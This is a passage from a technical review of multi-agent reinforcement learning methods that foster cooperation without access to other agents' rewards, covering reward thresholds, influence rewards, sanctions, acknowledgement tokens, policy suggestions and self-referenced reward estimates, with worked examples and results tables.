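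## 2017 to 2026: methods that do without others' rewards

When agents can't see one another's rewards, or can't trust what others report, they need some other sign of whether cooperation is working. Researchers have used an agent's own past reward, its influence on other agents' actions, punishments that everyone can see, and messages about something other than rewards. Most of these methods replace access to others' rewards with another kind of access, and one still needs everyone's rewards during training.

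### An agent's own past reward

A partner that defects usually costs an agent reward, so the agent may be able to detect defection without seeing what the partner does or earns. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, built a strategy for two-player games on this idea. The agent has a cooperative policy and a selfish one, and keeps track of its average reward so far. It follows the cooperative policy while that average is above a threshold T, and the selfish policy otherwise:

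$$T = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}$$

Here ρ_CC is the agent's average reward per step when both agents cooperate, and ρ_CD is its average when it cooperates with a defector. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how lenient the agent is.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so α = 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7. If the partner starts defecting after ten rounds of mutual cooperation, the agent's average falls to 2.73 after one defection and 2.5 after two, and the agent then defects as well. After a hundred rounds of cooperation, it takes 12 defections to bring the average below 2.7. The partner can raise the average again by cooperating while the agent defects, which gives the agent 5 per round. In the longer game, two such rounds bring it back above 2.7. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize".

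They prove two guarantees for games that go on long enough. If the partner always cooperates, both agents' average rewards approach those of mutual cooperation. If the partner's policy leaves the agent with less than T in the long run, the partner gets no more than it would from mutual defection. The proof assumes, among other things, that the long-run average reward doesn't depend on where the game starts.

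The guarantees still let a partner gain by defecting occasionally. In the example, a partner that defects in just under 10% of rounds keeps the agent's average above 2.7 and earns almost 3.2 per round instead of 3. A smaller α would reduce this gain but make the agent more likely to mistake bad luck for defection.

While playing, the agent needs only its own observations and reward, but training requires a simulator that also supplies its partner's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained the cooperative policy by having two agents play each other, with each receiving its partner's reward as well as its own at every step. This is the prosocial objective from their other 2017 paper, with equal weight on both rewards. For the selfish policy, each agent learned from its own reward alone. They then simulated games between the trained policies to set a threshold for each time step.

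The main test was Fishery, in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see across it. Fish are young when they appear and mature as they swim to the other side. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature fish 3, so the pair earns most when each agent leaves the young fish for the other. Agents using the threshold rule cooperated with cooperative partners and quickly stopped cooperating with defectors, even though they never saw their partners act.

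Peysakhovich and Lerer also used a version of the video game Pong in which the player who scores a point earns 1 and the opponent loses 2, so the pair does best by never scoring. In a risky variant, the opponent instead loses 20 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, which keeps the average loss at 2. The table gives results for the ordinary game, then the risky one. Safety is the agent's reward against a defector minus what it would have earned by defecting too. The last column shows how much more a partner earns by cooperating with the agent than by defecting.

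| Strategy | Reward against a copy of itself | Safety | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 / −0.7 | −18.4 / −23.6 | −12.3 / −12.8 |
| Always defect | −5.9 / −5.8 | 0 / 0 | −18.4 / −22.6 |
| Threshold on own reward | 0 / −0.2 | −4.6 / −12.2 | 3.3 / −5.7 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −1.6 / −3.6 | −5.2 / −3.1 | 2.6 / 2.5 |

In the ordinary game, a threshold agent's partner did better by cooperating. In games of 1,000 steps with rare losses, the partner did better by defecting, because it could score many times before the agent could detect the defection from its own average reward. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an earlier strategy by the same researchers, still gave partners a reason to cooperate. It judges each of the partner's actions by how much the partner can expect to gain from it, so it doesn't have to wait for a loss. But it has to see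 those actions and estimate the partner's gains, which takes more computation and may be impossible when much of the game is hidden.

### Influence on other agents' actions

An agent that can see what others do can also learn from how they respond to it. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agents an extra reward for changing other agents' behaviour. Agent k learns from a weighted sum of its environment reward and the influence reward, c_k.

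The influence reward comes from asking how agent j would have acted if agent k had done something else:

1. Find the probabilities of agent j's possible actions, given what agent k actually did.
2. Replace agent k's action with others it could have taken, and find agent j's probabilities in each case.
3. Average these probabilities, weighting each case by how likely agent k was to take that action. The result describes how agent j would act without knowing agent k's choice.
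4. Measure how far the probabilities in step 1 are from this average.

Added up over all the other agents, this gives

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j \mid \tilde a_k, s_j)\,p(\tilde a_k \mid s_j)\Big]$$

where s_j is what agent j observes, ã_k stands for the actions agent k might have taken, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

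For example, suppose agent k is equally likely to walk to the apple field or stay where it is. Agent j heads for the field with probability 0.9 if agent k does and 0.1 if agent k stays, so agent j's average probability is 0.5. If agent k walks to the field, its influence reward is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If agent j's probability were 0.5 in both cases, the influence reward would be zero.

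The formula rewards an agent for influencing agent j, whether it helps agent j or scares it away. In Commons Harvest, an agent could earn this reward by driving its rivals off a patch. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may influence one another in uncooperative ways, and that the results may depend on the game and on the weight given to influence.

The influence reward increased cooperation in the experiments, and a recorded game of Cleanup suggests how. One agent with this reward moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still. The other agents could therefore tell from its movements when apples had appeared outside their view, and they changed their plans accordingly. Such signals make it easier for agents to time their cleaning and eating. They don't in themselves reduce the reward for free-riding, so it is less clear why influence should solve a social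 dilemma than why a social preference should.

Jaques and colleagues also applied the influence reward to messages. Each agent sent a symbol at every step, and the influence reward trained only the part of its network that chose the symbol. Listeners learned how to act from their own environment rewards, so they had no reason to react to a message unless it was useful. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages also earned higher rewards, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Commons Harvest. Jaques and colleagues note that repeated play may explain why the messages were honest, since a speaker that lies loses influence over time.

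### Predicting others instead of reading their policies

The basic calculation requires agent j's actual policy to work out what j would have done in situations that never happened. It also requires agents with the influence reward to act first, and they can influence only agents without that reward.

Jaques and colleagues removed both restrictions by giving each agent a second network that predicts the other agents' next actions from everyone's previous actions and the agent's own view. Each agent trains this network on the actions it observes. To calculate its influence, the agent gives the network actions it could have taken and compares the predictions. Because these predictions can be wrong, the agent is rewarded only for influencing agents it can see.

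This version doesn't need other agents' rewards or policies, but every agent must receive all the others' latest actions at every step, both in training and while acting. Sharing actions in real time is easier to justify where behaviour is public, as on a road, than inside a home.

The agents earned more in both games than ordinary learners. Jaques and colleagues also compared them with agents that had the same prediction network but no influence reward. The network alone helped somewhat, and the influence reward helped further. Jaques and colleagues also report higher collective rewards than Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents, which had access to everyone's rewards and scored 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Commons Harvest. They trained five runs per method with the best settings they found but took the inequity-aversion scores from previous work, so that comparison is less controlled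 than the one with their own baselines.

### Public punishments

Agents can learn from public punishments without seeing each other's rewards. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues let every agent observe every punishment in the group, while each agent otherwise learns on its own. An agent trains a classifier on these events to predict which behaviour the group disapproves of. It also has a built-in motivation to punish what the group punishes.

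In Cleanup, for instance, if a few agents fine others for staying in the apple field while the river fills with waste, the rest can learn to recognise this behaviour and fine it too. The fines then discourage free-riding without any agent comparing its rewards with others'. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, an agent fined others because it saw that they were earning more.

But a group can just as easily settle on a harmful norm. If the early punishments happen to fall on agents that clean, the classifier will learn to classify cleaning as wrong. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore studied when shared norms benefit the group. The method also depends on a reliable public record of punishments during training.

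### Acknowledgement tokens

Agents can also exchange a simple signal about whether things are going well. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, proposed a protocol that uses tokens of a fixed value x. It starts from the same kind of measure that Hostallero and colleagues' agents send to their peers, a number z_i for how much better a step turned out than agent i had expected. Here the agents keep this number to themselves and exchange tokens in two phases:

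1. If z_i is zero or more, agent i sends a token worth x to each neighbour.
2. A neighbour j that receives the token adds x to z_j. If the result is zero or more, it answers with +x. If the result is negative, it answers with −x.

Each agent then adds the largest token and the lowest answer it received to its own reward.

Suppose x is 1 and an agent in Commons Harvest has just eaten an apple, which leaves it better off than it expected. It sends a token to a neighbour whose z is −2. The token raises z only to −1, so the neighbour answers with −1, and the apple is now worth 0 to the agent that ate it. If the neighbour's z had been 0, it would have answered with +1 and the apple would have been worth 2. An agent can therefore learn that it prospers at a neighbour's expense without finding out what the neighbour earns, because the answer shows only whether the neighbour's situation is above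 or below a certain level.

Phan and colleagues report more cooperation in three social dilemmas than with earlier methods in which agents reward or penalise one another. They also tested the protocol with agents that deviated from it and with messages that failed. Such tests matter because the protocol relies on honesty. Sending an answer doesn't reduce the sender's own reward, so a hostile agent could answer −x every time. The token's fixed value also brings back the problem of scale, since a token of 1 hardly affects an agent whose rewards are in the hundreds.

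The tokens change only the rewards that agents learn from, so the trained policies can act without tokens. If the agents keep learning, they have to keep exchanging tokens.

### Action suggestions

In the method of Jin and colleagues, agents suggest policies to one another. Each agent i learns its own policy and, for every other agent j, a suggested policy, choosing the suggestions that would most improve its own return. One penalty keeps each suggestion close to j's actual policy, and another keeps each agent's policy close to what the others suggest to it.

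A version of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section shows how this can lead to cooperation. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability p, and each suggests that the other cooperate with probability s. An agent gains 4 − p when its partner cooperates instead of defecting. Cooperating itself costs the agent 1 + s, if it assumes that the partner follows its suggestion. If each penalty is the squared difference between the two policies, added up over both actions and multiplied by 5, the best suggestion and the best new policy are

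$$s = p + \frac{4-p}{20}, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = s - \frac{1+s}{20}$$

If both agents start by cooperating with probability p = 0.5, each suggests that the other cooperate with probability s = 0.675, and the other raises its p to about 0.59. Repeating this brings p to 0.9, where it stops because s can't exceed 1. Cooperation increases because an agent gains at least 3 when its partner cooperates, while the partner loses at most 2.

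Through the suggestion, one agent conveys part of its interests to the other, including some indication of how much it stands to gain, since the gap between s and p grows with that amount. Jin and colleagues multiply the penalties by the typical size of the agent's own gains and losses, so an agent whose rewards are all ten times larger would make the same suggestions. Like Demir and colleagues' rescaling, this avoids the problem of arbitrary scales but also hides real differences in the size of agents' rewards.

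### The bound on collective return

Jin and colleagues support the method with a lower bound on the collective return J after the agents update their policies:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + G - C\sum_i D_i - f - \sum_i \frac{K_i}{2}\sum_{s,a}\big(\tilde\pi_i(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\big)^2$$

G is the sum of the improvements the agents would expect if everyone followed their suggestions. D_i measures how much agent i's policy changed, and the constant C sets its weight. In the last term, π̃_i is the joint policy made up of agent i's own policy and its suggestions, and K_i is the largest gain or loss that any action could bring the agent. The bound is therefore higher when agents expect large improvements, change their policies gradually and make suggestions that match what the others do.

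The term f depends only on the old policies, so Jin and colleagues leave it out when they choose new ones. But f still lowers the bound, which guarantees only J(π_old) − f even if no policy changes and every suggestion matches the others' behaviour exactly. The bound guarantees that an update helps only if G exceeds all the subtracted terms, including f. It therefore gives a reason for agents to keep their suggestions realistic, but it doesn't prove that each update improves the collective return.

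### How suggestions compare with shared values and policies

The experiments covered small versions of Cleanup and Commons Harvest, a navigation task and a predator game. In the predator game, every agent does best by letting the others chase the prey, although all of them are better off if everyone joins in. Jin and colleagues trained each method five times, using PPO as the common basis:

| What the agents share | How suggestions compared |
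|---|---|
| Outputs of their value functions | Better in almost all tasks |
| Parameters of their value functions | Better in almost all tasks |
| Parameters of their policies | At least as good, with faster learning |
| One central value function trained on the total reward | Better in some tasks |

Agents with an extra reward for helpful acts, such as cleaning the river, also did well, and did best in one game. But to design such a reward, one has to know in advance which acts are helpful. Jin and colleagues had no such reward for the navigation task, where cooperation doesn't correspond to particular actions.

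In the two-agent predator game, both agents learned to almost always suggest chasing the prey. Performance fell sharply when Jin and colleagues removed the penalties linking policies to suggestions. None of the comparisons involved inequity aversion or direct reward sharing, so the results don't show how much the agents lose by not seeing one another's rewards.

The agents exchange suggestions and action probabilities only during training. Afterwards, they act without messages, although in the formal model their policies take the full game state as input. The method needs N² policies for N agents. In the predator game, communicating with fewer neighbours reduced overhead with little effect on performance, while communicating half as often lowered performance more.

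Jin and colleagues state that their method offers no formal privacy guarantee and that they did not measure how much information leaks. They also assume that agents make honest suggestions, but an agent could exaggerate how much it wants others to cooperate, much as it could exaggerate its rewards under a joint objective. Jin and colleagues propose reputation systems or incentives for honesty as future work.

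### Help that leaves no trace

All these methods rely on some visible effect of cooperation or defection, whether in an agent's reward, its partners' actions or their messages. In 2026, Malenfant and Richards studied a game in which an agent can't tell that another has helped it (*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*). They named it the Manitokan task, after a practice among Indigenous peoples of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for unknown others to use.

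Two agents move around a small grid with one key and two locked doors, one for each agent. An agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door. When both doors are open, each agent gets another 1 and the episode ends, so the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. Agents see only the nine cells around them, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner has used it and put it down or never touched it.

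This isn't a social dilemma, because an agent loses nothing by dropping the key once its own door is open, and both agents want the shared reward. Agents struggle to learn that dropping the key leads to the reward, because the reward comes later and only if the partner has already learned to find the key and open its door.

Malenfant and Richards trained nine algorithms with ten random seeds each, including VDN, QMIX, variants of PPO, a method with a learned communication channel and a plain policy gradient. After training, all nine opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Some agents learned to open their own door and then kept the key. Agents trained with VDN or QMIX stopped dropping the key altogether and often failed to open even one door.

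Telling agents whether their own door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. Telling them their own previous action helped only the plain policy gradient agents, which learned to open both doors far more often than random agents. The other methods that Malenfant and Richards tested with this input, including QMIX and a version of PPO, still failed. The order of past actions also mattered, since agents that received their last eight actions in a scrambled order almost never succeeded.

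A bonus for dropping the key after opening the door made agents learn faster, but a penalty for holding on to it made them avoid the key. Agents never learned to open both doors with only the individual reward, and with only the shared reward they opened both much less often than with both rewards.

### A correction for the agent's own learning

Even the successful policy-gradient agents were erratic, with large swings in how often they opened both doors. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the shared reward, which depends on a partner whose policy keeps changing. They derived an extra term for each policy update to account for these changes, then simplified it so that an agent uses only its own policy:

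$$\text{self-correction}_i = \frac{\nabla_{\theta_i} J_c}{\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_i(a_T \mid o_T)\right]}$$

Here J_c is the expected shared reward, θ_i are the parameters of agent i's policy, and a_T and o_T are its action and observation at the final step. The derivation is not always rigorous. For example, it equates the denominator with the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness, although the two have opposite signs, so the experiments are better evidence for the correction than the derivation is.

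After 26,000 episodes, policy-gradient agents with and without the correction opened both doors fairly often, but the results of those with self-correction varied the least. The version that used the partner's policy was less consistent. LOLA, which also anticipates how a partner learns, had a similar typical success rate but larger variation, and needs access to the partner's policy. When Malenfant and Richards reversed the sign of the self-correction, the agents competed for the key and opened both doors less often, so the term affects cooperation as well as stability.

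Self-correction doesn't need access to the partner's individual reward, policy or actions, but the agent must know which part of its own reward is individual and which is shared. This is easy in the Manitokan task because the shared reward arrives separately and is larger.

Seeing the partner's reward would probably not have helped an agent learn to give away the key in this two-player game. The partner receives its individual reward for opening the second door on the same step as the shared reward, so the giver would get no earlier sign that dropping the key had worked. With three or more agents, which Malenfant and Richards did not test, the giver would see a reward each time another agent opened a door with the key, starting before the last door opened.

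## October 2026: a test of whether true rewards are needed

The methods in the previous section replace others' rewards with something else to learn from, such as influence or suggestions, so they can't show how much worse a social preference works when the rewards it depends on are hidden. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in a preprint of 6 October 2026, which they revised the next day. Using existing social preferences, they compared agents that received the true rewards with agents that had to estimate them. Other researchers have had little time to check the results.

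### Judging others by one's own rewards

Each agent i trains a reward model f_i, a small neural network that predicts the agent's own reward for a step from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then applies the network to a step taken by agent j:

$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j')$$

Suppose an agent has learned that moving onto an apple gives it a reward of 1. When it receives the record of another agent doing the same, its model predicts a reward of 1 for that step too. Mohamed and colleagues call preferences built on such estimates self-referenced, because the estimate is the reward the agent itself would have received in the other's place.

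The model can process another agent's observations only if they look like its own, so every observation in these games is arranged around the agent that receives it. In Cleanup, for example, each agent sees itself at the centre of its window.

An agent that settles into cleaning the river stops eating apples, so its model could lose the ability to recognize when an apple is eaten. To prevent this, each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own past steps that had a nonzero reward and continues to train the model on them. For the first 20,000 steps of training, the agent trains the model but does not use its estimates.

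### Two places for the estimate

Mohamed and colleagues used three preferences. The benevolent preference adds the others' average reward, multiplied by a weight α, to the agent's own reward. Their version of social value orientation is also a weighted sum, in which an angle sets the balance between the agent's reward and the others'. The third preference is inequity aversion.

An agent can add the preference to the reward it learns from, as earlier methods did with true rewards. In Escape Room with five agents, this makes pulling the lever worthwhile. Suppose two agents are pulling, two are at the door, and α is 1. If the fifth agent also goes to the door, the door stays shut. The agent gets 0 and the others average −0.5, for a total of −0.5. If it pulls the lever instead, it loses 1, but the others get 10, 10, −1 and −1, which average 4.5. The total is now 3.5.

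The other option is to leave the reward alone and change the policy update. PPO trains a second network, the critic V_i, to estimate the return that agent i can expect from an observation. Actions that turn out better than the critic expected become more likely. Agent i can use its own critic and reward model to score agent j's steps in the same way:

$$\delta_{ij} = \hat r_{ij} + \gamma V_i(o_j') - V_i(o_j)$$

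A positive score means that, judged by agent i's experience, the step went better than expected for agent j. The algorithm adds up these scores over the following steps, giving later steps less weight. Under the benevolent preference, it averages these sums over the other agents, multiplies the average by α, and adds the result to the score for agent i's own action. Agent i therefore becomes more likely to take actions that tend to coincide with good outcomes for others.

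The score resembles the evaluations that Hostallero and colleagues' agents send to their peers, but agent i calculates it without a message from agent j. The agent no longer maximises a fixed objective, because the scores it adds also depend on what the others chose to do. Averaging also weakens the effect of any one agent's action as the group grows. In Escape Room, benevolent agents that used the estimates this way reached at least two-thirds of the best possible total with up to ten agents, but earned nothing with twelve.

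### Looking ahead

When the preference is part of the reward, it is based on a comparison of running totals of past rewards. These totals can be misleading in Cleanup because an agent that has just cleaned the river has a low total even though apples are about to grow for it. Another agent with a strong aversion to being ahead may therefore stop eating.

Mohamed and colleagues' look-ahead corrects for this. Agent i's critic assigns a value to the other agent's next observation, and the look-ahead adds that value to the other agent's total. The cleaner then gets credit for apples it can expect to eat. In five-agent Cleanup, the look-ahead doubled the collective return of inequity-averse agents that used estimates.

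In Escape Room, the look-ahead also got learning started under the other two preferences. Agents that never reach an open door have no examples of the reward of 10 to train their models on, so they can't recognise it when others receive it. The critic may already value some positions above others, which gives the preference differences in value to act on. Inequity-averse agents solved the game without the look-ahead in groups of three to twelve.

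The look-ahead doesn't help agents with every preference. Benevolent agents in Cleanup collected about 300 fewer apples with it than without it. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the drop to the agents getting credit for benefits they hadn't yet produced.

### How the comparison worked

The main tests used five agents in Escape Room and Cleanup and seven in Commons Harvest. Every agent could see the whole game and learned separately with PPO. Mohamed and colleagues compared plain agents, which had no social preference, with true-reward learners and with self-referenced agents that used their estimates either in the reward or in the policy update.

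Mohamed and colleagues used three random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a training run, to choose the settings for each kind of learner. They scored each candidate by its average minus its standard deviation, which favours settings that work reliably. They then trained the chosen settings from scratch on eight new seeds and reported only those results, so that luck during tuning would not distort the comparison.

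They made the choice once by collective return and once by Nash welfare. The results below use the collective-return choice unless stated otherwise. With five agents, Escape Room has a best possible total of 17:

| Preference and source of others' rewards | Escape Room: collective return | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: lowest agent return | Cleanup: Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 37 |
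| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the reward | 0.0 | 1,512 | 0 | 85 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | 178 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates in the update | 0.0 | 590 | 40 | 102 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates in the reward with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 270 |
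| Social value orientation, true rewards | 14.9 | 1,405 | 5 | 65 |
| Social value orientation, estimates in the update | 4.7 | 1,205 | 84 | 210 |

### Where estimates were enough

Agents with estimates could solve Escape Room, but only with the right combination of preference and placement. The benevolent agents' average of 15.7 is consistent with seven perfect runs and one that earned about 7. Mohamed and colleagues tried 16 self-referenced variants at each group size from two to twelve agents. At least one variant reached the best total at every size, but the number that came within 10% of it fell from seven variants in groups of two to two variants in groups of seven or more.

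Inequity aversion failed in the policy update because it only changes how much weight each agent's score gets. Being ahead doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so the agent has no reason to avoid it.

In Cleanup, self-referenced agents produced about as much as true-reward learners with the same preference, as long as the estimates went in a suitable place. Inequity-averse agents did better with estimates than with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues think the true rewards hindered these agents by making cleaners look poorer than they were.

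The look-ahead is a more likely explanation for that advantage. If the look-ahead doubled the agents' return to 1,353, they collected about 680 apples without it, fewer than the 964 collected with true rewards. The main comparison didn't include agents with both true rewards and the look-ahead, so it doesn't show that estimated rewards are better than true ones.

### Where true rewards produced more

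In Commons Harvest, agents have to leave apples uneaten. The table includes a control that merely rescales the agent's own reward and ignores everyone else's. The last column gives the average step at which agents ate apples, out of 1,000:

| Preference and source of others' rewards | Collective return | Lowest agent return | Nash welfare | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | 211 | 28 | 30 | 46 |
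| Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 6 | 195 |
| Benevolent, estimates in the update | 416 | 8.5 | 36 | 195 |
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 744 | 3 | 27 | 349 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | −1,935 | −771 | 0.2 | 88 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates in the reward with look-ahead | 271 | 0.3 | 15 | 77 |
| Control with rescaled own reward | 302 | 31 | 42 | 108 |

Benevolent agents that used estimates instead of true rewards earned twice the plain agents' return and ate their apples four times later on average. When one of these agents strips a patch of apples, its critic assigns a lower value to the other agents' positions, so their scores fall and the agent becomes less likely to repeat the action. With true rewards, the benevolent agents' return was another 58% higher.

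Estimating rewards is hardest in this game. Agents see it as an image, and a separate reward model learned too slowly because few steps give a reward. Mohamed and colleagues instead attached a small model to the policy network's image features, which the network had not learned for predicting rewards. A hit from the fining beam also carries a reward of −50, so the beam dominates what the model learns. The researchers suggest that a better model might narrow the gap.

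Inequity aversion with true rewards averaged −1,935, with a 95% interval of ±4,576. These figures would fit one run of about −15,500 and seven near zero, so the average is a poor guide to a typical run. Mohamed and colleagues report that the agents almost stopped harvesting or fined one another. In groups of nine, almost every learner with a social preference collapsed, whether it used true rewards or estimates.

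### Who bears the cost

In five-agent Cleanup, the benevolent group was the most productive of the true-reward groups. It collected about 1,530 apples but left its poorest agent with nothing. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Nash welfare was only 70, although the agents averaged about 300 apples each.

The fairest self-referenced group had inequity aversion and the look-ahead. Its Nash welfare of 270 was almost equal to its average return, because all five agents earned similar amounts. Each ate about a fifth of the apples. The two lowest earners did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split. This group collected about 12% fewer apples than the most productive one, a difference within the uncertainty of the eight runs.

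Using estimates doesn't by itself make a group fair. When benevolent agents put estimates in the reward, their poorest agent got nothing. When they put the same kind of estimates in the policy update, the poorest got 83, but the two lowest earners still did 89% of the cleaning.

The advantage also depends on group size. With three agents in Cleanup, inequity aversion with true rewards had a Nash welfare of 265 on the new seeds. The self-referenced learner that scored best during tuning had 246, although the intervals overlap. With seven agents, the best self-referenced group had a Nash welfare of 198, compared with 41 for inequity aversion and 80 for the benevolent preference with true rewards.

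In Commons Harvest, one benevolent agent with true rewards ate about 560 of its group's 657 apples. Benevolent agents using estimated rewards divided the apples more evenly, but the poorest still ended with 8.5, less than a third of what the poorest plain agent earned. The control had the highest Nash welfare, so Mohamed and colleagues warn against treating high welfare in this game as evidence of cooperation.

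In Escape Room, successful groups of either kind kept sending the same three agents to the lever, where each lost 1 per episode. To spread this cost, Mohamed and colleagues let each agent keep a ledger of everyone's average return over past episodes, with its own estimates for the others. An agent that has been ahead then learns from a reduced reward:

$$r_i - \kappa\,\text{ahead}_i\,[r_i]_+, \qquad \text{ahead}_i = \frac{a_i}{a_i + c_i}$$

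Here a_i is the agent's average lead over the others, and c_i is the absolute value of its own return plus the average absolute value of theirs. κ sets how strongly the reward is reduced. If the two agents at the door always get 10 and the other three always get −1, each agent at the door has a_i = 8.25 and c_i = 13.25, so ahead_i is 0.38. With κ = 1, its reward of 10 falls to 6.2.

With this ledger, inequity-averse agents shared the lever work in all eight runs, and the lowest earner gained 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1. The group's total fell from 17 to 13.1. The agents chose independently, so they often sent the wrong number to the lever. In a benevolent group with the ledger, each agent pulled on the first step with probability 0.35. The chance that exactly three of five did so was

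$$10 \times 0.35^3 \times 0.65^2 \approx 0.18$$

which matches how often it happened. Replacing the separate ledgers with one shared record of true returns hardly changed the result. The agents needed a way to agree on whose turn it was, and more accurate information about past rewards didn't provide one.

### When agents see only part of the map

In another test, each agent saw only the 15 × 15 cells around it. Benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update still collected about 1,280 apples in Cleanup. True-reward learners collected about 1,900 but again left their poorest agent with nothing. When Mohamed and colleagues gave the agents' networks a memory, these totals rose to 1,725 and 2,196.

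Inequity-averse agents with estimates in the reward and the look-ahead collected no apples. Their estimates were not the problem, since the correlation with the true rewards was between 0.98 and 0.99, as high as with the full view. Two further tests pointed to the look-ahead:

| Inequity-averse agents in Cleanup with the partial view | Without look-ahead | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rewards | 111 | 0 |
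| True rewards | 573 | 0 |

The look-ahead uses agent i's critic to estimate the value of what agent j sees. With a small window, agent j can see a part of the map that agent i has never seen from that position. The critic's estimate is then wrong, and agent i reacts to a gap that doesn't exist. In the policy update, a similar error only adds noise to the scores.

Removing the look-ahead restored only 111 apples, so the look-ahead may not be the whole explanation. The agents that collected 573 apples with true rewards had their own tuned settings, so the gap between 111 and 573 doesn't isolate the effect of estimating rewards.

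Self-referenced agents also lost their advantage in fairness in Commons Harvest with memory and the partial view. Doubling the training to 14 million steps helped only the benevolent agents with true rewards, and one of their two settings then left the poorest agent better off than any self-referenced setting did.

### When agents value apples differently

In the main tests, all agents had the same reward function, but in the Cleanup test from the first section, an apple is worth 2 to two agents and 1 to the other three. A self-referenced agent in that test assigns its own value to every apple, so it misjudges some of the others' rewards by a factor of two.

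The self-referenced groups still divided the return more evenly. Under the benevolent preference, their poorest agent earned 101, compared with 1 for the poorest true-reward learner. The figures were 224 and 117 under inequity aversion, and 121 and 16 under social value orientation.

But the true-reward learners, which had access to the difference, didn't act on it either. In every group, the agents with the higher value ate about as many apples as the rest and got about twice the return. The test therefore can't show whether wrong estimates would mislead agents that would otherwise have acted on the difference. Mohamed and colleagues suggest testing agents with a strong aversion to being ahead, which should react to the difference if they can see it.

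### What the agents still know

The results support Mohamed and colleagues' claim that social preferences can work without direct observation of others' rewards, at least in these games. But the agents could work out most of what was hidden. Each agent learns the reward function from its own experience and, during training, receives every other agent's observations and actions. In the main tests, all agents have the same reward function, so each can infer the others' rewards much as a Prisoner's Dilemma player who knows the payoffs can infer its partner's reward after seeing it defect.

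The experiments therefore show that agents don't need rewards reported separately when they can calculate them from behaviour, but not what happens when rewards are truly private. Unequal apple values test this only mildly, because the same event still produces the reward for everyone. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle agents whose rewards come from different events, or from events that don't appear in the observations.

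They also say that their agents use only information the agents could have obtained by watching. This is true when each agent sees the whole map. With the partial view, the training program has to give each agent the others' windows, including areas it can't see.

For the same reason, the method offers little privacy. In the electricity example from Jin and colleagues, a household that shared all its observations and actions could reveal more about its routine than one that shared a reward at each step. Agents can't lie about their rewards, since these are estimated rather than reported, but they could still misreport what they observed.

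The comparison is also limited because all the agents used PPO, and Mohamed and colleagues selected the agents' settings on only two or three seeds. Each learner had its own settings, so differences between placements may partly reflect tuning. Each agent also has to run its networks on everyone's steps, so doubling the group size quadruples the total computation.

### Inferring what others want

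If agents have different values, one agent could try to infer another's values from its behaviour. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from what it does, usually with records that pair observations with actions. The paper proposes a harder version, in which the system must infer another agent's policy from a stream of observations alone.

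A self-referenced agent estimates another agent's reward from what happened to that agent, so it assigns a reward of 1 even if the other agent walked onto an apple by accident. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from the other agent's choices, assuming that they served its goals. This can reveal unfamiliar goals, but it is less reliable when the other agent is still learning and often makes mistakes.

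Behaviour also rarely identifies a single reward function. An agent that cleans the river might value clean water or the apples that follow. The scale of rewards is arbitrary too, so if apples are an agent's only source of reward, its behaviour can't reveal whether each one is worth 1 or 2.

Researchers have used prior knowledge to narrow down the possible reward functions. Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, trained an agent on many tasks, then used that experience to infer another agent's reward function from fewer than 100 recorded runs. Wu and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, started with a set of possible reward profiles and estimated which ones fitted each member of a team. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, how well they recovered the true rewards depended heavily on those initial profiles.

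In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, George and colleagues (2023) studied agents that consider others' interests. Their earlier sympathy-based agent inferred another agent's rewards from that agent's behaviour, then learned from a weighted sum of the inferred rewards and its own. Inferred rewards can have any scale, so the method multiplied them by a constant to match the scale of the agent's own rewards.

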